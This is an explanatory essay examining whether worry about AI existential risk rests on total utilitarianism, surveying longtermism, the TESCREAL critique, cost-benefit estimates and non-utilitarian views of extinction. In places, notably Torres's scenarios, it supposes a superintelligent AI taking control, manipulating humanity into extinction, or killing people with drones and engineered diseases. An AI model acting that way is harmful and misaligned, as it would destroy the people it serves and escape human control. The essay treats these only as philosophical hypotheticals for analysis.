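# Does concern about AI risk rest on a utilitarian value framework?

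## Why do critics say that concern about AI risk is utilitarian?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and some AI company executives warn that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Some critics trace this worry to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, with everyone's counted equally. Total utilitarianism adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so creating a happy person makes the world better. For a total utilitarian, the loss from human extinction would go far beyond the people killed, because it would also include every good life that might have followed. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are the best known of the critics who say the warnings about AI rest on this reasoning. Many of the people giving the warnings reply that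 they don't need utilitarianism to justify them, because an AI catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, which almost every moral outlook condemns.

Not everyone accepts that creating happy people improves the world. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and never being born harms nobody because nobody exists to be harmed. This disagreement matters most for existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism as the view that it is the overriding one. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It began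 with a focus on global poverty and became a large early source of money and people for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

Calling concern about AI risk "utilitarian" can be a claim about its history, its logic or the motives of the people who hold it. The historical claim is that utilitarian thinkers and the movements they inspired created the concern. The logical claim is that the argument for reducing AI risk fails without utilitarian premises. The claim about motive is that utilitarian beliefs drive the people who are concerned. One of these claims can easily be true without the others. For example, a person may first hear of a danger from a utilitarian and then fear it for the sake of their own children. Critics have argued mostly from history, and their evidence begins with a handful of philosophical texts.

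### From Parfit to strong longtermism

Most later writers start from a thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and the few thousand years of civilisation so far may be a tiny fraction of its whole history. A total utilitarian reaches this conclusion by adding up the wellbeing of all the people who could live in that future. Parfit noted that others could agree, including people who care most about the future of science, the arts and moral progress.

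Opponents of nuclear weapons had already made this point. In *The fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell wrote that extinction would kill everyone alive before their time and also cancel all future generations, which would be a separate and even larger loss. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the number of future people in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* (1983). He assumed a constant population of roughly five billion, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a span of ten million years for a successful species. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes, or 500 trillion people yet to come.

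The expected value of a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is the size of the loss multiplied by that change in probability. If we count Sagan's future people, the policy saves 500 million lives in expectation. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, it saves about 8,000. Saving 8,000 lives would be a good return on many public budgets, but a government could find other ways to save as many, while nothing in ordinary public health compares with saving 500 million. The difference, a factor of more than 60,000, comes entirely from counting people who do not yet exist. Sagan offered his figure only for readers who insisted on a numerical measure, and alongside it he listed the loss of culture and science and of the significance of our ancestors' lives.

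In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that an advanced civilisation could get 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second from each. He divided the total by the 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second that he attributed to a human brain, and concluded that every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated human lives. Even if only biological people are possible, at ten billion per star, the loss exceeds ten trillion potential lives per second of delay.

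Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should focus on reducing existential risk rather than on advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could now cause would last years or decades, so the chance of ever settling them matters far more than the date. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Critics most often quote his statement that for standard utilitarians, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. The answer was less clear for person-affecting utilitarians. Extinction would take some 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss in the same range as those from world poverty and disease, and Bostrom described preventing it on that view as "very important but not completely dominating".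 If those people had some chance of living long enough to enjoy the settled cosmos, they would have far more reason to avoid catastrophe, but also far more reason to hurry, since they might otherwise die of old age first.

Ten years later, Bostrom stated his assumptions more openly in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value depends neither on when it occurs nor on whether the person already exists. He called this a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and declined to judge between that class and its rivals. If a population of one billion lasted on Earth for a billion years, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives, so reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. From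 such figures he derived "maxipok", the rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He also listed grounds for concern that do not depend on this calculation, including a duty to pass on what earlier generations built.

Maxipok has since lost support even among people who focus on the long-term future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, rejects it, arguing that people can influence the long-term future in many ways besides preventing existential catastrophe. Focusing only on catastrophe would make sense if almost all likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless.

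The most careful defence of strong longtermism is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, the latter a co-founder of effective altruism. Its benchmark is bed nets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill expect at least 10<sup>24</sup> future lives. On that estimate, according to Thornley's *Summary*, spending on pandemic preparedness would save around 200 million lives per $100. The calculation assumes total utilitarianism, though Greaves and MacAskill call the assumption inessential. They concede that the case for preventing extinction may rely on "controversial views in population ethics", because on a person-affecting view the absence of future people is no loss.

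They make an exception for AI. If a superintelligent system fixed the course of civilisation for ages, a large population would exist either way, but the system would affect whether those people lived well or badly. That matters on nearly every view of population ethics. This reply applies to a future full of badly-off people, but not to the human extinction that many public warnings describe.

### Torres's case

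Torres contributed to this literature before criticizing it, publishing *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, an introduction to existential risks, in 2017. In *Against longtermism*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres wrote as a "former longtermist" who had come to see the outlook as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres argues that longtermism is dangerous because it ranks humanity's potential above the people who exist. The article opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety research, that climate change will not be an existential risk unless there is runaway warming. Torres treats the remark as typical of people who disregard a disaster once they are sure somebody will survive it. Torres argues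 that longtermists turn morality into "an abstract numbers game", which leads them to play down past atrocities and gives them a "moral excuse" to dismiss future ones.

Torres later used a thought experiment to show the philosophical basis of the complaint. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to kill a million people a thousand years from now. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born a thousand years from now. If the well-being lost is equal, the two acts are equally bad under a theory that counts only total well-being, yet most readers will feel sure that Joey has done something terrible and Suzy has not. This is a serious objection to total utilitarianism, but it needs a further step to count against concern about AI, because a machine that killed everyone would be killing people, as Joey does.

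Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied that Torres had made the quotations surprising by cutting them short. Torres had quoted the line about priorities one to four without its opening words, "for standard utilitarians", which made a statement of what one theory implies look like Bostrom's own view. Balwit added that Bostrom is not even a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results. She also pointed out that Torres had quoted Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind" but left out his next sentence, in which he suggests that people should perhaps regard both a collapse and an extinction as unimaginably bad.

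Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom articulates, whatever he privately believes, and that Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, had discussed "Bostrom's view" in the same way. Torres added that total utilitarianism drove the argument about astronomical waste in any case, and cited Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher sympathetic to longtermism. Carlsmith had told an EA conference that the simplest argument for caring about the long-term future is the one available to a hedonistic total utilitarian. Torres also said that the field advises powerful people and that about $46 billion was then committed to EA causes. That sum included the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed.

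Balwit is right about the quotation, because the missing words change the sentence's meaning. Torres's point about the substance is fair but too broad. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom says that utilitarians are not the only ones who should care about the waste. He says the conclusion holds for anyone who adds lives up without giving each less weight as their number grows, and who does not discount the future. Someone who values friendship, character and beauty can meet both conditions. The enormous numbers therefore depend on adding up lives across time, which total utilitarians accept and many other people accept in part.

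Some defenders conceded more than Balwit did. In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield agreed that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that they do not apply to newer statements, above all Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

### Objections from other quarters

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk themselves, argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated their field. They said it combined transhumanism (the hope of using technology to go beyond human biology), total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They objected on political grounds that few people hold this combination of beliefs, yet those who do were defining which catastrophes count and which remedies everyone else should accept. Cremer and Kemp wanted the study of extinction to continue with a wider range of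 values and more democratic control, which makes sense only if people can care about extinction without accepting the techno-utopian approach.

Philosophers outside the field have objected on other grounds. Amia Srinivasan, reviewing MacAskill's first book in the London Review of Books in 2015, doubted the method of comparing expected values. She argued that nobody can assign a probability and a value to a radical reorganisation of society, so people who rely on such comparisons will tend to leave existing institutions as they are. In articles for Radical Philosophy, Alice Crary denies that anyone can see what matters morally from the detached "point of view of the universe" that utilitarians claim to take. She argues that pretending to do so draws attention away from the political and economic causes of present harm.

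Kieran Setiya's objection, in a 2022 essay for Boston Review, is the one that applies directly to Sagan's 500 trillion. Many people think that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad, a belief philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. MacAskill had argued against it in *What We Owe the Future*, and Setiya defended its appeal. If the intuition is correct, the absence of future generations is not the vast loss that the longtermist sum requires. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 8,000 expected lives, which counts only people alive now.

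### The TESCREAL paper

In 2023 critics extended the charge from one philosophy to seven ideologies. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the last part of a series on eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, Torres traced both AI "boosters" and AI "doomers" to a common source. Gebru and Torres published an academic version, "The TESCREAL bundle", in the journal First Monday in April 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s), singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will soon surpass human intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

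The paper's main question is why anyone is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, the paper's answer is that the values behind the goal are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary explains that Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, the first of which began with Francis Galton after Darwin, and connect eugenics to AGI through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that old eugenic attitudes, including racism, ableism and sexism, remain widespread among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm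 marginalised groups and centralise power.

Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but that a system meant to do everything has no specification to test it against. They also argue that the builders of such systems use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks with proper safety protocols and not to try to build AGI. Their advice should appeal to some of the people they criticise, since anyone who expects AGI to kill everyone also has a reason not to build it.

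Accusing someone of eugenics is also different from accusing them of utilitarianism. Eugenicists rank human beings by their supposed quality, while utilitarians hold that equal amounts of well-being count equally, whoever has them. But Torres often cites a passage that connects the two. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and early effective altruist, suggested that saving a life in a rich country might matter more, other things being equal, than saving one in a poor country, because of the effects on later generations. Torres wrote that such reasoning could be used to support white supremacy. Balwit replied that Beckstead values the two lives equally in themselves, that other things are not equal because money saves more lives in poor countries, and that Beckstead was giving his own money to poor countries while he wrote the thesis. She answers the accusation about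 his attitudes, but not the worry that someone who values people partly for their effect on the far future will tend to favour those who already have wealth and influence.

In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan criticizes how Torres groups the seven ideologies together. Brennan grants that the concept can help outsiders follow conversations whose participants take transhumanist ideas for granted, but objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all. An effective altruist, Brennan argues, can easily find the arguments about AI convincing and have no interest in transhumanism or extropianism.

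More recent critics trace the same genealogy with a different emphasis. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres to argue that the humanity which AI safety promises to save does not in practice include Black and other marginalised people, and that fear of an apocalypse spurs believers to develop AGI first. The second point fits several companies whose founders warned of grave danger and then joined the race. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that longtermist ethics is used to justify sacrifices in the present. One of its examples is the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would be "a form of murder". The example fits badly, because Andreessen was speaking of people who die in car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and one can find their deaths terrible without giving any weight to people not yet born. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy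 Doctrine* (2025) acknowledges that longtermism can be a reason either to fear AGI or to build it.

### How far the history holds

The historical claim is largely right about the modern field and its vocabulary. "Existential risk" is Bostrom's term, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his best-known calculation is utilitarian. Effective altruists later paid for much of the research. But the bundle of ideologies explains less about why some people came to fear AI, because it also includes people, such as "effective accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as they can. Torres says that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. If so, that shared vision cannot explain why they disagree about the danger.

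Concern about AI risk is also older than the movements. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people start a machine too fast for them to stop, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. His argument didn't appeal to the number of people who might live in the future.

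## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on counting future generations?

People who aren't utilitarians might have good reasons to act on AI risk even if utilitarians had invented the subject. To find out, we can count only people already born and see whether precautions are still worth their cost. We can then add future generations to see whether total utilitarianism makes the case as overwhelming as longtermists believe.

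### Counting only people alive now

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that effective altruists were making their case harder than necessary. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052, and pointed out that AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know". People who hear the argument in this form have to decide whether the danger is real, but they can do so without deciding how much people in the year 30,000 matter.

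Alexander had to invent a choice on which the two approaches would disagree. In his example, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander thought that real choices rarely look like this. He valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 present lives, which good charities could save for about $30 million, and he expected $30 million spent on existential risk to reduce the chance of an apocalypse by much more than one in a million. His argument depends on the size of that reduction, which nobody has measured.

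*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist 2022), by a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, makes the point with a spreadsheet. It combines Cotra's forecast with Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that AGI, if it arrives, has a 7.9 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. For a 23-year-old man in Britain, it estimates a 3.7 per cent chance of dying from AI within 30 years and a 5.3 per cent chance of dying from natural causes, so AI would account for 41 per cent of his risk of dying young.

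The figure is probably too high, because Carlsmith's estimate includes outcomes in which people permanently lose control of the world but survive. But if the true risk were only a tenth as large, it would still match an average American's chance of dying on the roads over the same 30 years. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist conceded that this would not justify the work on selfish grounds, since one person can barely change the risk, and does the work "for consequentialist reasons". People usually leave it to governments to deal with dangers that threaten everyone and that nobody can reduce alone.

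### What a government should pay

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply it to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The method starts from the value of a statistical life. Officials estimate this value from how much money people will give up to avoid small risks, for example by buying bicycle helmets or turning down dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

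Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of the danger mostly on Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

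Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the chance of catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, the package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate that US regulators use, reduces this to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even ignoring future generations and all foreigners. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, the main value of a statistical life instead of $7 million, and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

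The weak point in the argument is the claim that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine all the worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and don't argue for it at length. On their cautious figures, the package would not pay for itself if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

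The case for the AI spending is less fragile. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious figures, the benefit to living Americans alone would justify spending $10 billion if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible will still reject this spending, but that disagreement is about AI rather than population ethics.

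Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should not use the longtermist argument, because it "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice now. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, and voters would reject that. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it starts from what citizens will pay for their own safety.

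For the same reason, it gives little support to some measures that longtermists want. A refuge in which a few thousand people could survive and rebuild civilisation would do almost nothing for anyone else alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only to the extent that citizens value humanity's survival for its own sake. If every American were willing to give $5 each year, that would raise $1.65 billion.

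Ord replied that longtermists can think everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still accept limits on what a government may force the present generation to give up. His own long-term target for spending on existential risk was about 1 per cent of world output, which is hardly extreme. Shulman and Thornley answered that they meant the argument from the enormous number of future lives, and that an official can't use the more moderate arguments to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. Both replies seem right. Longtermists can be moderate, but a finance ministry still needs a threshold for funding, and the interests of living people provide one.

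In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) looks at AI alone and reaches far larger sums. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. How much a country should spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With no weight on future people, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

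Jones had little evidence for these inputs, so he ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs. It was zero in 33 per cent, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, adding one future generation as large as the present one raised the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Counting future people therefore raises the amount worth spending, but whether to spend anything depends mainly on the size of the risk and whether money can reduce it.

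### Is total utilitarianism enough?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) shows that counting future people often doesn't have its supposed effect of turning a good case for reducing existential risk into an overwhelming one, even for a total utilitarian. He builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*.

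Suppose each century that people survive has value *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of surviving this century is then *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> and so on, which adds up to *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, that is the value of five centuries. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers the probability of extinction by *f* × *r*, so it is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*, whatever the level of risk. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 18 per cent gains a tenth of a century's value, and so does cutting it from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The first cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the people it saves still face a 20 per cent risk in each later century.

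A tenth of a century is still a large benefit, since with ten billion people alive at a time it amounts to 100 billion years of human life. But in the model, a minute reduction in risk does not bring an astronomical benefit. On Bostrom's 2013 figures, reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, the same reduction is worth roughly 700 lives.

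Under two more generous assumptions, the gain is still smaller than the value of the present century. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent gains half of the present century's value. If all centuries are equally valuable, but the policy lowers the risk by a tenth in this and every future century, it gains five-ninths of that value.

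The enormous numbers do return if existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, a hypothesis known as the "time of perils". If the risk drops to 0.01 per cent per century after this one, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries, and the cut from 20 to 18 per cent gains 200 centuries. How soon the risk falls matters as much as how far. By Thorstad's figures, the gain is 160 centuries if the perils last for two centuries, about 27 if they last for ten, and a tenth of a century if they last for fifty.

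Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds no account of how wisdom would make the world thousands of times safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety and less on consumption. Thorstad replies that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk, and that countries tend to leave each other to pay for global safety. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI might also follow the settlers.

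Thorstad leaves the argument most relevant here for another occasion. A superintelligent system that shared human goals might end the time of perils by managing every other danger. Many people who worry about AI expect this, and if they are right, the first such system could decide almost everything that follows. Even someone who gives the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance should value the cut in risk from 20 to 18 per cent at about two centuries, some 20 times what the simple model gives. But the hypothesis is a belief about technology, and it does not follow from total utilitarianism. A total utilitarian who expects danger to continue indefinitely has no astronomically strong reason to work on AI risk. Thorstad's objection does not affect the calculations by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones, because they do not rely on later centuries.

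### The argument for hurrying

Counting only people alive today can work against those who want to slow AI down, as William MacAskill noted in his reply to Alexander. People who learn how important AI is, but don't care about the distant future, may notice how much it could do for them and decide to build it faster.

The same tension appears in *Astronomical Waste*, and Bostrom (2026) quantifies it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only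 20 years, making 60 in all, the limit is 33 per cent.

People may reasonably refuse such a gamble even when it raises their life expectancy. Few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom accounts for this using an estimate of risk aversion from health economics. But in the simple choice between launching now and never launching, this adjustment lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

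A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay balances the fall in AI risk against the deaths of 2.5 per cent of people each year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years. In both cases, the chance that everyone will die is still 19 per cent at launch. Waiting another year would lower that chance by about two points, but about 2 per cent of people would die that year who would have survived an earlier launch and benefited from it.

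Valuing the near future more than the distant future usually lengthens the delay, and giving priority to the old, sick and poor shortens it. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Jones mentions a similar finding from his own earlier work, that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

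Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and accepts that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a longer wait. In the discussion on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, he added that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people.

Many commenters there objected to Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a risky operation and a slow decline. A patient chooses for himself, they said, but here somebody would choose for eight billion people who disagree about it. Others objected that living people want more than long lives. They also want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and some would find a world run by superintelligence repellent. Bostrom answers part of this in the paper by noting that although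 people who love their grandchildren may prefer to wait, those who love their grandparents may prefer to hurry. That doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which living people can hold as strongly as any wish about themselves. Another commenter pointed out that an AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in a condition worse than death, a possibility the model omits.

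Bostrom's most important assumption may be a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Person-affecting ethics gives a reason to hurry only when combined with the transhumanist hope that superintelligence will cure ageing for people now alive. Someone who expects AI to bring only cheaper goods and somewhat better medicine has much less to gain, and by Bostrom's formula should accept much less risk.

For people who hope that superintelligence will save the lives of those now alive, concern for the present generation supports safety research, careful testing and a short pause near the end of development, but it supports a long delay only if the danger is extreme. If the risk of extinction starts at 95 per cent and falls each year by only 2 per cent of its current level, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 28 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban and think that superintelligence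 would almost certainly kill everyone, can therefore defend a very long delay for the sake of people alive today. A person who puts the risk at 10 per cent cannot easily do the same. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 70 per cent of the people now alive would die during a 50-year moratorium. Anyone who expects superintelligence to save them but still wants the moratorium must care about something besides how long existing people live.

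## Can other moral views explain why human extinction would be bad?

Philosophers who reject total utilitarianism have proposed several reasons to want humanity to continue, apart from wanting living people to have long lives. They disagree about whether extinction would be bad at all if it hurt nobody.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, like the difference between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On an equivalence view, nothing else about extinction is bad. On a further-loss view, the state that follows is also bad, because there would be no more happiness, art or science. Pro-extinctionists think that this state would be better than humanity's continued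 existence, usually because life involves so much suffering or because people destroy nature.

Almost everyone in this debate thinks that a catastrophe gets worse with each person it kills. They disagree about what happens when the last person dies. Equivalence theorists count only one more death, further-loss theorists think there is also an extra loss, perhaps an enormous one, and pro-extinctionists think the world improves. Most pro-extinctionists still forbid killing. David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children.

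In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligent AI persuades everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the AI used good arguments and no coercion, while further-loss theorists could still think the outcome a colossal tragedy. If the AI instead attacked with drones and engineered diseases, both groups and nearly all pro-extinctionists would condemn it.

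Torres, a leading critic of longtermism, is "with some qualifications" an equivalence theorist, and favours measures to prevent catastrophes that could lead to extinction, because of the suffering and death they would cause. This is a non-utilitarian reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, although Torres doubts that AI will kill everyone and has some sympathy with further-loss and pro-extinctionist arguments. On prevention, Torres disagrees with people who fear an AI catastrophe mainly about how likely it is.

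However, an equivalence theorist has little reason to treat extinction as special. On this view, a disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone, so preventing a likely pandemic could deserve more money than preventing an unlikely extinction. Torres makes one exception, which is that people who knew everything was ending might despair in a way that people in other disasters do not, because they could not take comfort in the thought that life would go on.

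Some further-loss theorists, on the other hand, might not count an AI takeover as extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. As Torres points out, an AI that killed every human being could qualify as humanity under such definitions. A total utilitarian would still count the deaths, but might think enough happy machines made up for them. Most people would find that monstrous, so in this case they have a stronger objection to an AI takeover than a total utilitarian does.

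### Reasons that do not depend on future happiness

Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, which are harms to existing people. Those harms are enough to condemn anyone who exposes billions of people to a deadly AI without their consent. The chance of a 1,400-year life, which is central to Bostrom's case for hurrying, wouldn't obviously justify the risk to someone who had refused to take it.

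But a contractualist of this kind has no complaint about a peaceful and voluntary extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualism does not rule out claims by people who might exist. But then a couple who decided against having a child might owe that child a justification, which is hard to believe.

Samuel Scheffler bases his explanation on the lives of people who already exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Their own lives would be no shorter, yet most would be horrified, and a project such as searching for a cure for cancer would lose much of its point. According to an essay in the New Statesman (2020), Scheffler thinks some of the strongest reasons to prevent a distant disaster may be "the interests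 and concerns of those alive now". He also argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so anyone who values friendship or singing has a reason to regret a world without them.

Scheffler's account fits what many people feel about their children and their work. Its weakness is that people have this reason to continue humanity only while they have such attachments, so a generation content to be the last would have lost much of it. Toby Handfield agrees that the main reasons to prolong the species come from particular attachments, specifically those of the final few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice.

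In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to sustain humanity. He contrasts this with the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives. Similarly, one can want a language to survive without wanting it to have as many speakers as possible. Owen Clifton of Queen's University gives another reason to look beyond happiness. Losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, even though a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness.

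The difficulty for Frick is saying what has this value. He imagines a world in which each generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives there, but history, cultural traditions and the bond between parents and children do not. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns complains that philosophers use the word in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. The answer matters for AI risk because if our culture is what has value, machines might carry it on after killing us, and if the species is, a small captive population might be enough to preserve it.

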